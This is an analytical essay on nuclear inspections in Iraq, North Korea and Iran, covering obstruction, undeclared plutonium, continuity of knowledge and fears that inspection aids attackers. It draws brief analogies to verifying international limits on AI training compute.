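### Why Iraq obstructed the inspectors

Iraq had destroyed most of its weapons by the early 1990s, but its obstruction in those years concealed evidence of past programmes. It also kept Al-Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, until UNSCOM supervised the plant's destruction in 1996. Outsiders who suspected Iraq of hiding something in those years were largely right. The obstruction after 1995 is harder to explain, because Iraq had much less to hide and was risking an attack.

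**Fear for the regime.** Coe and Vaynman rely on a 2018 study of the captured recordings by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. He found that almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved Saddam's palaces, the Special Security Organization or similar sites. Saddam and his officials discussed in private whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. A visit to a palace could reveal how Saddam's guards protected him, and the United States was supporting people who wanted to overthrow him.

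The location of the obstruction is weaker evidence than it seems. The Special Security Organization had hidden weapons as well as protecting Saddam, and the palaces were large enough to conceal serious weapons work, so Iraq would have obstructed inspectors at the same sites if it had been hiding weapons. UNSCOM also deliberately sought access to these sites from 1996, which would have produced more confrontations there whatever Iraq's motive. The recordings are more convincing, since the officials had no reason to invent a fear of coups when talking to one another, and so is the absence of weapons at the end. But fear of coups does not explain the obstruction at the Ministry of Agriculture in 1992 or the false declarations.

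Many people concluded after the invasion that Saddam had wanted Iran and his enemies at home to believe that he still had weapons. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a Yale journal of international studies, defends this view using what he told the FBI after his capture. His statements are poor evidence of what he thought in the 1990s, because he was a prisoner explaining a disastrous policy to the government that had defeated him.

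Saddam's earlier conduct fits the theory poorly. Iraq repeatedly said that it had destroyed its weapons. It handed over its records in 1995 and let inspectors destroy missiles in 2003, with an American army on its border. Pauly found no new support for the theory in the Iraqi records. Saddam may have seen some benefit in Iran's uncertainty, but there is little sign that he obstructed inspectors to create it.

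**Saddam came to believe that complying would not end the sanctions.** Pauly argues that threats work only if the target believes that giving in will end the punishment. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, hoping for immediate relief from sanctions, and got none. In March 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said publicly that Iraqi compliance on weapons should not be enough to end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with or without inspectors.

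The best explanation of why Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998 is its belief, already several years old, that sanctions were permanent. The Iraq Liberation Act, which made the overthrow of Saddam official American policy, does not explain the decision, because Congress did not pass it until October.

Unlike Koblentz's argument, Pauly's does not explain why Iraq blocked some sites and opened others. Pauly also concedes that his theory fails to explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, when it had less reason than ever to expect a reward. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) suggests that Saddam may have let them back in because he thought the United States must know he had no weapons, and that France and Russia would protect him long enough for inspectors to find nothing. The threat of invasion alone could also have been enough to make him do so.

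The Iraqi government was also badly organised. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of its nuclear programme whom Pauly cites, argues that officials feared angering Saddam even when he had authorised disclosure. This helps explain the confused declarations, but it would not have led anyone to expel inspectors.

These motives are compatible, and each seems to have mattered most at a different time. Iraq lied in the early years because it feared punishment for what it would have had to confess. It then blocked particular sites to protect Saddam, and gave up on the whole process when it saw no prospect of relief. American officials noticed the obstruction each time and mostly concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be protecting the regime, but senior officials treated its refusals as evidence of weapons.

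### Can inspectors prove a negative?

In 1991 Iraq destroyed weapons without witnesses, along with records that could have shown this, so it could never fully prove what it had done. A document published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies covers 29,662 chemical munitions that Iraq said it had destroyed by itself. UNSCOM accepted that about 13,660 were gone, although Iraq had blown them up and nobody could count the pieces. Iraq said it had melted down another 15,900 empty munitions, which left nothing to check. About 100 more, which it said it had filled with biological agents, were missing.

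Inspectors could sometimes recover physical evidence. Iraq claimed that in 1991 it had destroyed 157 bombs designed for biological agents. UNSCOM had dug up 24 of them, and UNMOVIC found another 104 in 2003, which left 29 unaccounted for. These finds supported Iraq's account but did not confirm all of it.

Blix told the Security Council in June 2003 that inspectors had found no evidence of continued or revived weapons programmes. He added that weapons might still exist, but that nobody should assume so merely because items were unaccounted for (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). American and British officials often treated a missing record as the same evidence as a hidden weapon, which it is not.

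Critics of inspection thought the uncertainty was unavoidable. Middle East Quarterly, a journal sympathetic to the American position, describes Washington's view that inspectors could check a complete declaration but could not find what Iraq had hidden in such a large country. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro similarly argued that inspectors could not prove that Iraq had no active programmes.

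Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have settled whether Iraq still had weapons. In principle, inspectors could have watched every possible facility continuously and permanently, at a small cost compared with the war. Coe and Vaynman point out that the Iraq Survey Group did settle the question, despite an insurgency.

This is a good reply about what Iraq was doing at the time, since people stationed in a factory can see whether it is making weapons. It is much less convincing about the past, because no number of inspectors could have counted shells that Iraq had melted down years earlier. American forces recovered almost 5,000 more chemical munitions dating from the 1980s between 2004 and 2011, so even an occupying army did not find all the old stock quickly. The Iraq Survey Group also worked after the regime had fallen, when it could read captured files and question detained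 officials, which are conditions no government would grant inspectors voluntarily.

A limit on AI training would raise the same difficulty if a developer deleted its computer logs before the agreement began. Inspectors could monitor its chips from then on, but might never establish what it had already trained. Before asking for declarations, negotiators could require both sides to preserve records, which would avoid part of the problem.

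### Whether better inspections could have prevented the war

The Foreign Service Journal concludes that inspectors largely disarmed Iraq but that nobody outside the country believed it. The inspectors destroyed large stocks of weapons and the main biological weapons plant, and they made rebuilding difficult while they were in the country. But Saddam still hoped to resume the programmes after sanctions ended, so a lasting settlement would have needed permanent monitoring.

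Coe and Vaynman attribute the lack of an agreement to the transparency–security trade-off. They argue that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have accepted them, the United States would have been satisfied that Iraq had disarmed, and there would have been no war.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. By the late 1990s the United States wanted to remove Saddam as well as his weapons, so better evidence of disarmament would have met only one of its aims. In April 2002, seven months before the inspectors returned, President George W. Bush told an interviewer, "I have made up my mind that Saddam needs to go." Pauly concludes that by then Iraq could have done nothing to avoid an invasion.

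Doubts about the weapons still mattered, because they gave the American government its main public argument for war and made opponents less certain. Even the Arms Control Association, which wanted inspections instead of an invasion, published an assessment before the war that Saddam was probably rebuilding some of his programmes. More intrusive inspections could have weakened that belief, but Iraq also needed a credible American promise to leave the regime alone if it complied, which inspections could not provide. When Blix and ElBaradei urged Iraqi officials in February 2003 to be more forthcoming, one official replied that the war would happen whatever either side did.

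## North Korea: inspectors found a discrepancy and could not resolve it

Inspectors in North Korea faced a different problem from those in Iraq, where the government could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons. Within months of starting work in 1992, the IAEA had physical evidence that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but the evidence did not show how much more. The government refused to open the two sites most likely to settle the question, and the agency has never been able to determine the amount.

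### What North Korea declared

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. States without nuclear weapons that join the treaty promise not to acquire them and must let the IAEA check their nuclear material under a safeguards agreement. North Korea's agreement came into force in April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*).

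On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and plants. The list included a small working reactor at Yongbyon, two much larger reactors under construction, and a reprocessing plant that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium from it. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) reports that officials told the IAEA the plant had run only once, in the spring of 1990, and had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods.

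Inspectors had to ask whether this declaration was correct, meaning that what it listed was true, and whether it was complete, meaning that it listed everything. If a state declares 100 grams of plutonium and inspectors find 100 grams in the store, the entry is correct, but the declaration is incomplete if the state has another kilogram elsewhere. Inspectors can check correctness by going to the listed places and measuring. Completeness is much harder to check because they don't know where else to look. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reflects this difference by saying that inspectors were to "verify" correctness but only "assess" completeness.

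### How the samples contradicted the declaration

Inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and the liquid waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle freshly separated plutonium. North Korea allowed this, apparently because it did not know what a laboratory could learn from traces of dust. The inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that the agency had only just acquired these techniques through its work in Iraq.

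The dust gave the dates of separation. Plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into another element, americium-241, in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the count starts again from zero each time. After t years, the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is approximately:

2^(t/14) − 1

Plutonium-241 decays into americium, so there are about 5 americium atoms per 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. If the plant had run only in 1990, all the dust should have been the same age. Albright reports that the IAEA's measurements instead indicated separate runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

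The waste did not match the plutonium either. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is plutonium-240. Reprocessing extracts most of the plutonium and leaves a trace in the waste, but it doesn't change that share, so separated plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match. In North Korea's samples, they didn't. Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, compared them to two gloves that don't match in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that there was both plutonium and waste that North Korea had not declared.

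The agency also calculated that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed, which again implied more plutonium. North Korea replied that old waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the new, and that the IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied within the reactor. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes.

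Checking whether the declaration was correct had therefore given inspectors strong evidence that it was incomplete, but they could not tell how much plutonium North Korea had left out. The amount was a few tens of grams at most if the plutonium came from a small research reactor, but could be several kilograms if North Korea had secretly removed fuel from the larger reactor. Albright put the upper range at 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, but warned that such estimates might be too high because no analyst wanted to be caught guessing too low.

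### The two sites and the satellite pictures

A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but the waste is much harder to hide. Blix told the Security Council that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The IAEA therefore looked for waste stores, and the United States supplied satellite pictures of two possible sites at Yongbyon.

One was an outdoor site with a pattern of round and square holes, typical of the waste stores that came with Soviet research reactors. The IAEA knew the layout from a similar site near Baghdad. In later pictures, earth covered the holes, trees and shrubs stood on top, and the access road was gone. The other was a building 50 metres long, near the reprocessing plant. Early pictures showed two storeys, and trenches that could have held pipes from the plant. In later ones, soil hid the lower storey. IAEA officials had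 visited this building in September 1992, before they had the pictures, and had seen a one-storey military store. They had no equipment that could detect a basement.

North Korea had earlier invited the IAEA to visit any site, declared or not. Blix tried to use this invitation first, because a formal demand would be more dramatic. When North Korea refused, he requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The safeguards agreement allows the agency to request such an inspection, either in addition to routine ones or at places they do not cover, when it considers the state's information inadequate. The agency had never requested one at an undeclared site. Perricos recalls that states were reluctant to use the procedure because it implied suspicion.

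Under the agreement, inspectors needed North Korea's consent to visit extra locations. If it refused, the IAEA's Board of Governors could declare the access "essential and urgent" and call on the country to comply. The Board met in closed session that February, and officials showed it the satellite pictures. On the 25th, it endorsed the request without a vote and told Blix to report back within a month.

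North Korea objected that the sites were military, not nuclear, and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. Albright adds that North Korea feared setting a precedent for inspections of military sites. The transparency–security trade-off would predict these objections, which North Korea raised while the United States and South Korea were preparing a large joint military exercise. But they are less persuasive here than in Iraq. Both sites were inside a nuclear research centre, the IAEA wanted samples from particular places, and Blix offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, yet North Korea still refused. The secret it was protecting was most likely the plutonium itself, although nobody could prove this without samples.

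### From the notice of withdrawal to the war scare

On 12 March 1993, fifteen days after the Board's decision, North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, which only invited North Korea to meet its obligations. The United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. Inspectors could still check the seven declared sites but not the two suspect ones, and according to Fischer, North Korea continued to obstruct them.

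In spring 1994 North Korea had to refuel the reactor at Yongbyon, which threatened the other main evidence about the past, the fuel already inside. North Korea claimed that nearly all of this fuel had been there since the reactor started in 1986. The IAEA could test the claim by measuring a few hundred rods from known positions. Rods that had been in place for eight years would be much more irradiated than replacements, but irradiation also varies across the core, so inspectors had to know where each rod had been.

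North Korea began unloading fuel in May without the IAEA's measures in place. It used a fast new machine that Western intelligence had not known about, and had removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods later, in the storage pond, when nobody could have told where in the reactor each had come from. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported Blix's warning that only days remained. On 2 June the IAEA declared the opportunity lost.

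The fuel was also a new danger. Albright estimated that it held about 25 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 8, enough for four or five weapons if North Korea reprocessed the fuel. The United States broke off talks and sought sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. In mid-June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung. North Korea agreed to freeze its programme while the two governments negotiated, and the United States suspended its push for sanctions.

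### The Agreed Framework

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would build two modern reactors less suited to producing weapons material, at a cost of about $4 billion. The United States would also arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil, assure North Korea that it would not use nuclear weapons against it, and move towards diplomatic relations.

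The two governments postponed the question of how much plutonium North Korea had already separated. North Korea would not have to satisfy the IAEA about its original declaration until a significant part of the new reactor project was complete, but it would have to do so before the key nuclear components arrived. Fischer says people took this to mean a wait of at least five to seven years. He thinks the United States decided it could accept uncertainty about the past but not further production, even if North Korea declared the new plutonium and inspectors monitored it.

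This was a defensible choice. Future output was the larger of the two risks. One unfinished reactor, due for completion in 1995, could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. If it had started on time and run at that rate, it would have produced enough for at least 35 by 2002, though such projects often run late.

The freeze was also easy to check. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously from 1994 until the end of 2002, and they could see whether a plant was operating. But the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) records that North Korea refused them some samples and measurements. *Implementation of the agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (Blix, 1996) reported no progress on preserving the information inspectors would need to check the original declaration. So the evidence about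 the past could deteriorate before the date both governments had agreed to examine it.

### The collapse, and the years without inspectors

In 2002 the United States alleged that North Korea also had a programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. On 12 December North Korea announced the end of the freeze. Nine days later it began breaking the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras, and on 31 December the inspectors left at its request. In January 2003 it declared its withdrawal from the NPT effective. It announced its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. The test did not settle the old discrepancy, because by then North Korea had had almost four years to reprocess the 1994 fuel without inspectors present.

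Talks among six governments brought the inspectors back in July 2007. They confirmed that North Korea had shut down five plants, but the arrangement did not let them account for its nuclear material, so they could not measure its plutonium stock or return to the 1992 discrepancy. In April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. North Korea then ended its cooperation with the IAEA, the inspectors left within two days, and none has returned. North Korea tested another nuclear weapon in May 2009.

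The IAEA now depends on satellite images and published material. In 2026 it identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing state-media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un with satellite images of the building under construction (The Straits Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*). The photographs suggest room for up to 28 cascades, which are linked sets of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. By late October the original plant had a new extension, complete on the outside (Arab News, *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon*, 2026). Such images show that a building exists but are much weaker evidence of how much enriched uranium it produces.

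Daily Sabah's *North Korea expanding ability to build nuclear weapons* quotes the IAEA's current head, Rafael Grossi, as putting North Korea's arsenal at "a few dozen warheads". North Korea says the agency has no right to interfere with a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. President Trump sought a meeting with Kim in November but did not get one. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump sought Kim summit before Asia trip* cites a report that American officials had considered a statement asking for limits on tests without demanding disarmament. Even a successful meeting on those terms would have left the 1992 plutonium discrepancy unresolved.

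### Did inspection fail, or diplomacy?

Much of this history suggests that inspection worked and diplomacy failed. The IAEA detected a false declaration within three months, using a few samples. Its inspectors later monitored the freeze for eight years. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and again in 2009, but an inspector's finding didn't start either dispute. The 2002 dispute began with an American allegation, and the 2009 dispute began with a rocket launch.

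Inspectors at Yongbyon could confirm only that the plants they were watching stood idle. They could not show that North Korea had no enrichment programme elsewhere, and a dispute over enrichment ended the freeze. Better diplomacy might have saved the agreement, but it would have needed either wider access or a willingness to tolerate the uncertainty. Inspectors would have similar difficulty ruling out undeclared data centres.

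The events of 1993 fit a different explanation, in which exposing the discrepancy caused the crisis because nobody had agreed on a remedy. North Korea cooperated fairly well until the laboratory results came back. The IAEA could then demand access and report a refusal to the Security Council, but it could not offer North Korea anything in return for confessing. Once the United States offered reactors, oil and a delay, North Korea accepted inspectors for eight years. Laura Rockwood, who helped negotiate the 1992 safeguards agreement, told NK News that North Korea might still accept inspectors as part of a "package deal", though it was unlikely to invite them on its own.

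This explains the timing of the crisis better than its cause. The NPT did not forbid North Korea to separate plutonium, so it could have declared the full amount in May 1992 and placed it under inspection. Blix also told the Security Council that errors in first declarations were common and that states normally cleared them up. North Korea instead hid the material and then the waste, which suggests that it wanted plutonium beyond the inspectors' reach. A prior agreement on corrections might have made it easier for North Korea to back down, but would not have removed that aim. If the inspectors had missed the discrepancy, North Korea could have continued to produce plutonium while appearing to comply.

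### South Africa's different course

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. Its president, F. W. de Klerk, disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993, twelve days after North Korea's notice of withdrawal. The government invited the IAEA to go anywhere and gave it years of operating records from its uranium enrichment plants. Inspectors compared the records with the remaining material and interviewed people who had worked on the programme. Later that year the agency reported finding no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme survived.

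South Africa's account was hard to check because the government had destroyed many documents on weapon design, and because small errors in old production figures can add up to a significant quantity of uranium. Inspectors accepted the account because they could test it against many independent records and the government answered their follow-up questions. North Korea supplied few operating records and blocked the measurements that could have made up for the missing ones.

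The two governments also had very different incentives to be open. South Africa had made its weapons before it joined the treaty, so it could disclose them without admitting a breach, and it had already decided it no longer wanted them. For North Korea, correcting its declaration in 1993 would have meant admitting it had deceived the IAEA, and probably giving up control of material it wanted for weapons. An amnesty for past conduct could have made the deception easier to admit, but North Korea would probably still have had to give up control of the material.

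## Iran: inspection findings and the fear of attack

In 2015 Iran accepted closer monitoring than any state had agreed to without first losing a war. The IAEA found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear plants while inspectors were working in the country. Iran now keeps inspectors out of those plants and argues that their findings could guide the next attack. Two governments that fear each other's AI could make the same argument about inspecting data centres, so it matters how much of it the evidence supports.

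### What inspectors could see under the 2015 deal

Iran made the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It accepted limits on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power stations and to about 90 percent for a weapon. For 15 years, Iran was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium.

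Inspectors could visit the enrichment plant at Natanz every day, and instruments measured the enrichment level as uranium gas flowed through the pipes. The IAEA was also to monitor Iran's uranium mills for 25 years and its production of key centrifuge parts for 20. A secret enrichment plant would therefore have needed a secret supply of uranium and probably a secret centrifuge factory. This partly solved the problem of completeness, which inspectors had been unable to solve in North Korea.

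Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA access to more information and more places than an ordinary safeguards agreement. If the agency suspected secret work at an undeclared site, it first had to explain its concern and ask Iran for an answer. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the agency could request access, and the two had 14 days to agree on terms. If they failed to agree, a commission of the seven states and the European Union had seven days to advise on a solution. This required at least five of the eight votes, so the five Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Iran then had three days to comply.

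Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. The objection was fair for computer modelling or tests with ordinary explosives, but weaker for work with uranium, because microscopic traces can survive a thorough cleaning. Computer logs are much easier to erase than uranium dust, so the same delay would be more serious in a data centre.

The procedure covered military sites, but access to them was weaker. Inspectors made no routine visits, and the deal barred requests aimed at interfering with military activities. The deal also banned some work on weapon design but gave inspectors no specific way to check compliance. At Parchin, a military base where the IAEA suspected past explosives tests, Iranian staff took the samples themselves in 2015 under the agency's monitoring. These limits fit the transparency–security trade-off, but they left the most sensitive kind of cheating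 the hardest to detect.

### Compliance, withdrawal and the loss of the cameras

From January 2016 the IAEA reported regularly that Iran was carrying out its commitments. Iran twice exceeded its limit on heavy water, which is used in some reactors. Both times the excess was less than one percent, and Iran sent it abroad. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. His objections, which more inspectors could not have resolved, were that the deal's limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region.

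Iran soon lost most of what it had gained. Brookings' *There is an off-ramp in the U.S.-Iran crisis* describes foreign firms leaving quickly and oil production falling to a five-year low after American sanctions returned. In 2019, with much less to lose from a finding of non-compliance, Iran began to exceed the limits step by step while inspectors were still there to record it.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the deal's extra monitoring, under a law that parliament had passed after assassins killed a leading nuclear scientist. The IAEA's cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran held the recordings and promised to release them only if sanctions ended. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent that April. In June 2022, after criticism from the IAEA's Board of Governors, it removed the cameras. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*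 (2026) records that inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so the agency does not know how many centrifuges Iran has.

Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, because Iran's older safeguards agreement under the NPT remained in force. They knew much less about what Iran might be building elsewhere.

### The strikes of June 2025

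On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places, the first such finding in nearly two decades (Alvira, 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

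That June, Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA arranged to inspect it the same month but cancelled when the attacks began, and Iran has not allowed a visit since. Outlook India's report that Iran has never allowed inspectors to visit the plant is therefore accurate only for the period since the strikes. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

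In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) described the agreement as a chance to rebuild trust, but warned that the expected return of United Nations sanctions threatened it. The sanctions returned later that month. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement by mid-November. Iran formally ended it on 20 November, after the IAEA's Board demanded information about the bombed plants and the uranium.

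Inspectors had much better access to undamaged sites. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the IAEA counts 13 as unaffected by the June attacks. Grossi said in remarks carried by The New Arab that by January 2026 inspectors had visited all 13, but had not visited Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan, the three main sites that had been bombed.

### Continuity of knowledge

Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of where controlled items are and what has happened to them. Inspectors measure the uranium in a container, seal the container and point a camera at the storage area. On the next visit they check the seal and the recording, and if both are intact they can rely on the earlier measurement. If the record has a gap, the earlier measurement is no longer evidence of what is in the storage area.

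For Iran's enriched uranium, the record broke on 13 June 2025. The IAEA estimates that on that day Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60 percent material, and the remaining 8 were an estimate. The agency's yardstick for one weapon is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so:

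440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kilograms of uranium-235

265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

That is enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched the material further, but the figure is not a measurement of what Iran has now. Geo News (2026) reported a common view that much of the highly enriched uranium survived the bombing, but Iran has not told the IAEA how much survived or where it is. Some of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images in early 2026 showed regular traffic around an entrance there, but could not show what the vehicles carried.

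Grossi told reporters that inspectors would first check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). If the seals were intact, inspectors could restore much of the record. If the seals were broken, inspectors would have to measure everything again, and any missing uranium could be under rubble or in a secret store. Working out how many centrifuges Iran has would be harder, since it has had almost six years to make them without inspectors watching.

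A similar gap could do more damage to a limit on AI training. If inspectors find all 440.9 kilograms, they will know Iran has not used that uranium in a bomb, but chips can complete a forbidden run and still be in their racks afterward. At the speeds calculated earlier, 100,000 H100s could complete about 18 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in eighteen months.

### War, a disputed memorandum and a referral

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks that Grossi attended. The IAEA stopped its inspections throughout the country.

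News agencies describe the war's effect on nuclear sites differently. AFP reported in Arab News that the attackers struck nuclear facilities again, while *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, Reuters, 2026) identifies the closed sites as those bombed in June 2025. The IAEA's June 2026 account confirms AFP's report that the new war reached nuclear sites. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor. They also showed severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, which the agency does not classify as a nuclear facility. But the plants Reuters referred to were already closed to inspectors because of the earlier strikes.

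In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum meant to end the war. It provided for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium, waived American-backed sanctions and allowed 60 days to negotiate a wider agreement. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026), Grossi said the memorandum explicitly put this nuclear work under IAEA supervision, which would require inspections. Iran denied agreeing to any visit. WNYC's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran* quotes Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, as saying that only a final agreement, with practical steps to end sanctions, would settle the matter.

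Supervision of future work need not include an immediate right to visit bombed plants, so the two sides could sign the same text and expect different things. By December they had no final agreement, and inspectors had not returned to the enrichment sites. The only inspections since February had been at Bushehr.

On 10 September the four Western powers asked the Board to report Iran to the Security Council, and the Board agreed, in the first such referral for 20 years. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) explains that the four powers considered this step mandatory after the June 2025 finding, but that the Board had postponed it to give Iran more time. The Council met on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions.

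The parties also disagree about which Security Council resolutions still apply. Resolution 2231, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), ended the earlier resolutions against Iran and was due to expire ten years after the deal's adoption. Iran says it expired on 18 October 2025. The Western powers reply that the Council had already reinstated six older resolutions, which require Iran to stop enriching. The dispute affects whether Iran may enrich uranium, but not its duty to accept inspectors, which comes from its 1974 safeguards agreement.

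In its report of 13 November, the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. It acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back.

### Iran's argument and the Western reply

Iran's mission in Vienna answered the November report in a note carried by the state broadcaster (IRIB News, *ایران*, 2026). It argued that the United States, as a member of the Board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that there was no solid guarantee that it would not use the findings for further attacks. Iran said it had only delayed carrying out its obligations, not suspended them, while conditions made normal inspection impossible. It added that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. The IAEA takes the lack of such provisions to mean that no circumstances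 permit suspension.

At the Board meeting, the mission said that attackers would "certainly" use the information, according to Mehr News Agency's *إيران*. In Arab News' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*, Gharibabadi said the request for access was probably meant to show how well American weapons had worked.

Part of this argument is well founded. In November 2025 the Board asked for reports on the locations, quantities and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium, and on its centrifuges. Inspectors who found the surviving material would therefore have to tell the Board, which includes the United States, where it was. American officials clearly want such information, since the military offered a $20 million reward in November for information about Iran's nuclear programme. President Trump has also threatened further strikes. Iran therefore has reason to fear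 that an inspection would lead to an attack, though none of this proves that it would.

The Western powers replied on 19 November that there was "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out. Their September statement had also ruled out a nuclear safety reason. They have therefore answered a claim that the sites are too damaged or radioactive to enter, but not Iran's main objection, which is about what happens after the inspectors leave. On that point, they rely on Iran's legal duty to admit inspectors.

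Iran's choice of which sites to open doesn't show whether it fears attack or is hiding enriched uranium. It let inspectors into Bushehr in June and September, although it had reported four attacks on the site that spring. A state worried that inspections would help an attacker choose targets could safely open Bushehr, because everyone knows where it is and what it does. A state hiding enriched uranium could also open it, since the uranium is somewhere else. The same ambiguity arose over Saddam's palaces.

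Iran's conditions suggest it is also bargaining. In June it wanted an end to sanctions, and in mid-November it wanted a permanent end to the war. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of attacked sites while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). A condemnation might matter to Iran politically, but it would not stop anyone from using an inspector's report to choose a target.

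The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) takes the opposite view and calls transparency "the surest protection against attack". Such a strong claim is hard to reconcile with Israel's attack in 2025, which came while the IAEA was still verifying Iran's declared uranium. But Iran had ended the wider monitoring four years earlier, so its experience does not show that full transparency would have failed.

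### Did inspection help the attackers?

Austin Long, a political scientist then at Columbia University, predicted in 2015 that the deal would make an attack on Iran more effective. He had spent much of the previous decade studying military options against the nuclear programme. He wrote *If you really want to bomb Iran, take the deal* (Good Authority, 2015) to persuade American hawks to support an outline of the deal.

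His best argument was that the deal would make it harder for Iran to recover from an attack. Iran could replace bombed centrifuges if its factories survived, and American intelligence knew too little about the supply chain to be sure of destroying it. Under the deal, inspectors would watch that supply chain continuously, which would help the United States build lists of targets. The deal would also concentrate most centrifuges at Natanz, a much easier target than the deeply buried plant at Fordow. Even Iranian obstruction of inspectors would help, by showing intelligence agencies where to look more closely.

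Long also expected political benefits. If Iran had broken a deal backed by the United Nations, an attack would look less like unprovoked aggression, and sanctions would be more likely to survive it. He was considering an attack in response to an Iranian rush to build a bomb, not one after the United States itself had left the deal.

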